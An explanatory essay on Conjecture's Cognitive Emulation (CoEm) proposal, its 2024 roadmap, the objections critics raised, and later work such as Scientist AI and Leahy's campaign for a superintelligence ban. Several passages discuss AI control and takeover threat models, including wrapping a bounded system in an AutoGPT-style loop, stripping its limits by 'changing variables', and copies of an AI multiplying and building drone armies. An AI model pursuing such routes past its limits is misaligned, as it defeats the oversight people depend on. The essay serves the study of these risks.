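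### Bounded but not aligned

When Greenberg asked on Clearer Thinking how CoEm would lead to safety, Leahy said it was meant to produce a bounded system, meaning one that stays within known limits. "This does not give you alignment," he said, adding that he did not know how to build an aligned system or even where to start. In his example, a CoEm system ordered to shoot the user in the foot "takes off the whole leg", whereas an aligned system refuses and brings flowers.

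Leahy also said a CoEm system would not be an agent. It would have no personality or emotions, and its user would supply all the aims. He said it was not meant to turn a person into a "1,000x-smarter AGI". The published transcript gives his alternative as "1,001x AGIs", probably a mishearing of "1,000 1x AGIs", meaning a thousand AGIs of ordinary human ability. He added that if the mathematician John von Neumann could not have invented some technology, a CoEm system could not either.

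That ceiling alone would not be very reassuring. Earlier in the same interview, Leahy said that a thousand von Neumanns without a conscience could probably destroy the world, or at least start a third world war. So he also needed the system to have no aims of its own.

A user could undo both quite easily. AutoGPT, a program that became popular in spring 2023, puts GPT-4 in a loop. It prompts the model for a plan, carries out the first step (a web search, perhaps), feeds the result back and prompts it for the next step. Leahy said that if someone put such a loop around a CoEm system and told it to build nanotechnology, "you die". People can check one answer and its trace, but a loop may run for thousands of steps towards a goal that nobody has broken down into parts they understand. Leahy expected the guarantees to hold only while people asked for things they could understand and control.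 He also warned that breaking the guarantees would often make the system more powerful, which gives people a reason to do it.

In a Future of Life Institute interview quoted in *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, Leahy said he expected that someone could remove the limit on a CoEm system's intelligence and make it superhuman just by "changing variables", and that the system would then no longer be safe. He wanted a system that would not kill a responsible user who followed the exact protocol.

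Conjecture described the result as a shift from "misalignment risk" to "misuse risk". That would be progress if it worked, because a developer who wanted to avoid a catastrophe would at least know how. But safety would still depend heavily on security. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that the first such system might come with a 200-page manual of things not to do, and that its owners would need the kind of protection a state gives its secrets. If the system leaked, someone would remove the safety measures.

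The owners would then use the system to gain time. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quotes Leahy as proposing to produce huge amounts of economic value and offer people whatever they wanted in return for not building AGI. Meanwhile, the system would help researchers learn how to build an AI that really was aligned.

### The 2024 roadmap

In December 2024, Conjecture explained more fully how it would build this. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) defined "cognitive software" as anything a manager could write on a sheet of paper and expect an intern to do reasonably well. They thought developers should write, test and maintain such instructions as carefully as any other software.

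As a warning, Leahy and Alfour cited a former Oracle employee's web forum post about the company's database. The employee described code so tangled that after changing one line, programmers had to run millions of tests, which took days. Leahy and Alfour thought AI was worse, because Oracle's programmers can at least test one part of the code at a time, while AI developers can only test the whole network and hope that fixing one fault has not caused another.

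The plan has five phases, which also appear in the version of Conjecture's essay titled *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*. The first is a platform called Tactics, which was already open to users. A developer could write a one-line request to a language model, such as "a random fluffy mammal", and Tactics would turn it into a working online service. Tactics has little direct connection to safety. Conjecture built it because poor tools had slowed its researchers down more than a shortage of ideas had.

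The second phase is a programming language, CTAC, which is about halfway between ordinary code and written prompts. Conjecture borrowed ideas from Ltac, a language for building mathematical proofs on a computer, in which the command "try" attempts a step and restores the earlier state of the proof if the step fails. Conjecture wanted similar commands for AI, including one that would review a program's recent steps and pause it until a person had checked them. CTAC was still an early proof of concept.

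Conjecture's best illustration of CoEm is in the third phase. Voyager, a research system from 2023, uses GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 writes short programs, such as one for crafting a chest, and never controls the game directly. Later programs can reuse earlier ones. These programs control the game and store what the system has learned in code that a person can read. Conjecture proposed the same approach for a computer's keyboard and mouse. People could review each program before it ran, watch it and stop it while it ran, or study the record afterwards.

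Voyager also shows how this can go wrong. Its early programs were sensible, but later ones, such as "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2", did narrow jobs that a better programmer would have covered with one general tool. A person can read any one of these, but a library of thousands would be nearly as hard to understand as a neural network. Conjecture called preventing this the key problem of the phase and hoped to solve it with better debugging tools and measures of complexity.

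Some abilities, such as a writing style, do not fit into short programs, so the fourth phase deals with the networks themselves. Conjecture wanted to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check what the model had concluded from each, and undo any lesson that went wrong. Ideally, the training would start with an "Empty Language Model", which has learned patterns of language and reasoning but no facts. Developers would then know what had gone into the Magic, even if they could not read it. Conjecture could not afford to train such a model and was experimenting with fine-tuning existing ones.

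CoEm itself is the fifth phase. The one example Conjecture gave of this work was to collect the tricks mathematicians use to find proofs, which they mostly pass on by word of mouth, and turn them into software that others could reuse. Conjecture left what human cognition is, and how to reproduce it, for "another day".

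## Objections to Cognitive Emulation and what became of it

Conjecture's February 2023 post drew dozens of comments, many from people who liked the aim but found no plan for reaching it. Others thought CoEm would be unsafe even if it worked, or would arrive too late to matter.

### Was there a research plan?

Garrett Baker asked Conjecture to name one concrete line of research it was pursuing, and bet that alignment problems would become apparent as soon as it named one. Another reader guessed that CoEm meant explaining language models piece by piece until little Magic remained. That reader liked the idea, but the only such result they had studied closely was for a single-layer network doing linear regression, which is far simpler than GPT-4.

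Three people spent a few hours discussing the post and published a list, *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*. They asked for an example of a CoEm experiment, past cases of powerful systems that people could understand, and the share of Conjecture's researchers who would work on CoEm. Someone replied on behalf of Conjecture and promised a post with answers "in the next couple of weeks". A reader later asked whether Conjecture still planned to write it, and nobody answered. The promised post does not seem to have appeared.

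Some answers appeared in Leahy's interviews and then in the December 2024 roadmap. The roadmap is a plan that names software and sets the order of the work, but it does not describe an experiment whose failure would have shown that CoEm was a mistake. Conjecture's own test, replacing people with CoEm systems and seeing whether anything breaks, could have been such an experiment, but the company does not appear to have published a result.

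Conjecture defended its secrecy by saying that details would help companies racing to build AGI. One reader found this odd, because a company with a method for controlling powerful AI should want its rivals to use it. The secrecy makes more sense if the same details would also help someone build the system without its limits. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a 2023 assessment by two anonymous writers, suggested showing the details to a few trusted outside researchers instead. The writers doubted that the project was feasible, but said the secrecy made it hard to judge.

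### Is the human range safe?

Conjecture had argued that people know a lot about building safe and useful institutions out of beings with human abilities. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied that people do not know how, and that this ignorance is a major reason for the AI race. He pointed out that nobody seems able to design a corporation whose most powerful leaders behave responsibly. Even organisations founded for AI safety had raced to build stronger systems and handed them to companies such as Microsoft with few controls.

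Another reader defended the institutions, arguing that food companies do not knowingly poison food as a matter of routine and that medicine now does more good than harm, both improvements on Victorian times. A third reader answered that some food companies add sesame, a common allergen, so that nobody can hold them responsible for failing to keep it out. Conjecture can accept both points, because it claimed only that human failures are familiar and usually survivable. That claim is weaker than saying that people know how to build safe institutions, and it is less reassuring when one of those institutions owns a CoEm system.

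The institutions also rely on people being slow and fairly few. A commenter on the list of questions asked whether an AI that writes long texts in seconds, around the clock, is still within the range of human abilities. A critic of the February post argued that one human-level AI running at human speed does little that its owner could not get by hiring someone. The critic added that a thousand of them running at a thousand times human speed are a completely different system, and someone has to make that whole system safe.

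Spencer Greenberg suggested how such a group could grow when he interviewed Leahy for Clearer Thinking. He asked whether a thousand AIs as clever as John von Neumann could make a billion dollars and use it to make another 100,000 of themselves, and whether those could build an army of drones. Each step sounded plausible to Greenberg. They were discussing AIs with goals of their own, which a CoEm system is not supposed to have. But even without such goals, a thousand tireless AI bookkeepers would produce more invoices than one auditor could check. Conjecture could limit the number and speed of its systems, but each limit would reduce the economic value Leahy hoped to offer the world in return for not building AGI.

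Leahy's own account of why people are mostly harmless raises another problem. He told Clearer Thinking that most people put some effort into a goal and then settle for what they have, and that most dislike hurting others. Greenberg added that people have many drives that hold each other in check. Conjecture expected to leave most emotions, values and desires out of a CoEm system, which would remove much of what makes people safe. Leahy could answer that a system with no aims does not need a conscience to restrain them, but then its safety would depend much more on its lack of aims than on its resemblance to people.

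Understanding a system may not be enough to predict its limits. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* gives the example of a scientist who fully understands a two-year-old's brain. The scientist would know what the child can do now, but not what the same brain could do at age 30. The comparison is weaker if a CoEm system gains abilities only through short programs that a person reviews first, as the 2024 roadmap proposed, but it applies fully to any part that keeps learning by itself.

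### Christiano's argument against imitation

Paul Christiano had examined a simpler idea related to CoEm years earlier. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, he considered a "copycat" AI that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its appeal is that it would never plot to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano thought the idea more sensible than it first appears but seriously flawed, because a machine usually cannot copy a person exactly and can only produce the closest approximation within its abilities.

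He imagined a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If the robot is trained with a reward for matching what the person does, stacking the blocks never earns the reward, because the person never takes ten seconds. Always knocking the pile over earns it 5% of the time, so the robot learns to do that.

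A more sophisticated measure gives the same answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one pattern of behaviour departs from another, and training would try to make it small:

divergence = sum over all actions of: robot's probability × ln(robot's probability ÷ person's probability)

A robot that always fails scores ln(1 ÷ 0.05), or about 3. A robot that sometimes stacks the blocks slowly, which is what the person wants, scores infinity because the person's own probability of stacking them slowly is zero.

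CoEm partly avoids this problem because its developers would build the reasoning out of steps they understood, so they could decide that a slow stack counts as a success. But the language models that supply a CoEm system's intuition learned by imitating human text, and they may copy people's mistakes where they cannot match people's skill. Christiano's own fallback was to have the AI maximise a score for how well it does what the person intended. He called this the only response that researchers really understood, though he also wanted to avoid some of its problems.

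### Can experts explain what they know?

Conjecture wanted systems that are good at chess for the same reasons people are. A club player rated about 1400 doubted that anyone could state those reasons. The player thinks a few moves ahead, no further than as a beginner, and had heard that grandmasters do not look much further. Most of the skill is a feeling for good moves and positions, built up over many games and puzzles. Players can sometimes justify a move afterwards, but they cannot pass the feeling on in words.

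The player had found AlphaZero unsettling because it seemed to play the same way. Its neural network suggests promising moves and evaluates positions, and a search then tries out some of those moves. If human chess also works like this, a program that plays for human reasons would have an opaque network at its centre, which is what CoEm was supposed to avoid.

Leahy's best reply is that chess is a poor model for science. A grandmaster only has to make the move, while a scientist has to explain a result well enough for others to use it. This is a good answer for work that ends in an explanation, but a weaker one for work that is mostly judgement.

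Even a written explanation helps only a reader who can follow it. Another commenter said that someone who looked into Einstein's mind without knowing any classical mechanics would understand nothing. Leahy had said he could trace his computer back to transistor physics with enough time and cooperation, but a user who needs an answer the same day doesn't have time to learn physics first and would have to rely on an expert, as people do now.

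A commenter with a background in neuroscience was more hopeful, because software has advantages over a person. Developers can read and edit a program's internals, restore it to an earlier state, and run it through the same test thousands of times with small changes. They can do this with ordinary neural networks too, so these advantages are not an argument for CoEm over its competitors.

### Could a slower method compete?

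Conjecture had conceded that its route to AGI was slower. One reader said they would have liked the project much more seven years earlier. Another thought CoEm resembled the AI that people had tried and failed to build before deep learning. A commenter with a neuroscience background expected the project to take 10 to 15 years, but mainstream AI to become catastrophically dangerous within about five. They guessed that finishing CoEm sooner might take hundreds of millions of dollars and hundreds of people. That estimate may be too high, because the commenter assumed the project would involve work on the brain's circuits, which Conjecture did not intend to copy.

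A more optimistic reader pointed to the race to sequence the human genome, in which a rival project started years after the public one, used a different technology and finished at about the same time. But the rival caught up because its method was faster, and CoEm's method was slower.

Alexandre Variengien, an intern at Conjecture in the summer of 2023, had a better answer. AI companies look for safety methods with a low "alignment tax", the extra cost of building a system safely. In his reading, CoEm accepts a high tax because it assumes that governments will control AI development and stop anyone from building a cheaper, more dangerous kind of AI elsewhere. He cited the restrictions on human cloning and US control of nuclear research during the Second World War as precedents. Variengien was trying to state Conjecture's view fairly and did not endorse all of it.

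This fits what Leahy told Clearer Thinking in June 2023, when he said that he was spending a lot of his time with policymakers and journalists and that governments should step in and stop the race. If they did, CoEm would not have to outpace other AI developers. But stopping the race would then do more than CoEm to prevent a catastrophe, and CoEm would be a way to use the extra time.

Kristian Freed worried about what would happen without such restraint. He quoted a Future of Life Institute interview in which Leahy said Conjecture would "fuse with one or more national governments" to keep its systems secure. Freed replied that a locked-away CoEm system would look much like any other secret AI, and the public would have to trust that it was safe. OpenAI had also presented itself as the responsible developer. Even if nothing leaked, news that CoEm worked could lead others to copy it without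 the same caution, and Freed asked whether CoEm was "just another horse entering the race". Conjecture's proposal for a single international AI project, MAGIC, would meet part of this objection, but only if governments agreed to it.

*Safeguarded AI*, a much better funded programme, later also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, committed £59 million to the programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees for what AI produces. The original plan included specialised AI systems that would use the programme's tools. ARIA dropped that part because general-purpose models were improving so quickly, and decided to concentrate on verification tools that could serve the next generation of AI.

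### Does anyone need to follow the reasoning?

Leahy wanted a reasoning trace because he thought a user cannot judge a program without knowing how it was made. But people can sometimes check an AI's output without knowing how the AI produced it, most clearly in mathematics. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, an AI system for proving theorems, had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The three included the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved.

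AlphaProof, which has no connection with Conjecture, writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step. Machine-checked proofs weaken the case for making powerful AI reason as people do. Once Lean accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the model found it by human methods or by one of the alien leaps that worried Leahy. People only have to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

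Few tasks have such a checker. A programmer could prove that a program for deleting duplicate photos never deletes the last copy of a picture, but only if they thought to require it. Nobody can write a formal statement of what it means to run a company well. Lean also checks only the proof, so it can't be used to detect what else a model did with an internet connection while searching for that proof. CoEm was meant to limit the whole system, including what it does while working on a task.

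ARIA is trying to extend this kind of checking to more software. It has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. A reasoning trace would still be useful where nobody can specify in advance everything a good answer must satisfy.

### What Conjecture built

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* reported that Conjecture had at least 22 employees in 2023 and that roughly a third of them worked on products. It found Verbalize, Conjecture's transcription tool, easy to use but no more powerful than free alternatives such as OpenAI's Whisper. In July 2023 Conjecture presented CoEm as a way to automate existing office work with "reliable AI macros" before moving on to harder problems. The roadmap followed 17 months later.

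The change of direction lost Conjecture some of its researchers, including Lee Sharkey, the lead author of its work on sparse autoencoders. A reader of the February post had warned that a small organisation does the most good by making parts that others can use, such as interpretability tools, whereas CoEm would matter only if it succeeded spectacularly. Another reader replied that a field without a solution needs some long shots. That was a fair reason to try CoEm, but the warning looks better in hindsight, because sparse autoencoders became a standard tool for studying language models and no other major developer seems to have adopted CoEm.

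In March 2026 Leahy announced in a retrospective that Conjecture was winding down. The company had not presented a complete CoEm system, so nobody has seen whether one would stay within its limits.

Work on useful AI without aims of its own continued after the company closed. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI". One part of the system would generate theories to explain observations, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories, giving a probability where it was unsure. The researchers also wanted to use the system as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero that year to develop Scientist AI.

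Scientist AI shares CoEm's lack of goals but not its human likeness. Its designers regard training an AI to imitate people as part of the danger, because the AI may pick up human motives such as self-preservation. They also do not rely on limiting it to human ability. Scientist AI therefore avoids the objections about chess intuition and fast copies of people, but its estimates must stay honest on questions whose answers nobody can check. Someone could also turn it into an agent, much as AutoGPT did with GPT-4, by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer.

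### Leahy's turn to a ban

After Conjecture, Leahy joined ControlAI, which lists him as its US Director. The nonprofit campaigns for a global prohibition on the development of superintelligence. It says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials. It does not support a moratorium on data centres because it thinks one would not address the risk of extinction.

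In *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned*, Leahy argued on technical grounds that nobody can build a controllable artificial superintelligence (ASI) without learning a great deal about how to build intelligence in general. An uncontrolled one is far easier to make and lies on the same technical path, so a project would discover the dangerous version on its way to the safe one. A careless experiment, a published paper or a departing employee could then be enough to cause a disaster. He concluded that a global ban with powerful enforcement must be in place before anyone even considers starting such a project.

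He was writing about superintelligence, which CoEm was designed to avoid. But in 2023 he had expected that someone could make a CoEm system superhuman just by "changing variables", so the argument also applies to his own proposal. At that time he hoped to build a CoEm system and use the wealth it produced to persuade the world not to build AGI, whereas he now wants the prohibition to come first.

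A reader of the essay agreed that a ban could buy time, and compared safety research to writing a textbook. The reader thought people would tend to follow the instructions for building a safe superintelligence if they were simple enough, and that some safety work adds to the textbook even without a ban. The reader would still feel much better if researchers spent 30 years aligning systems at the level of Anthropic's Mythos before going further.
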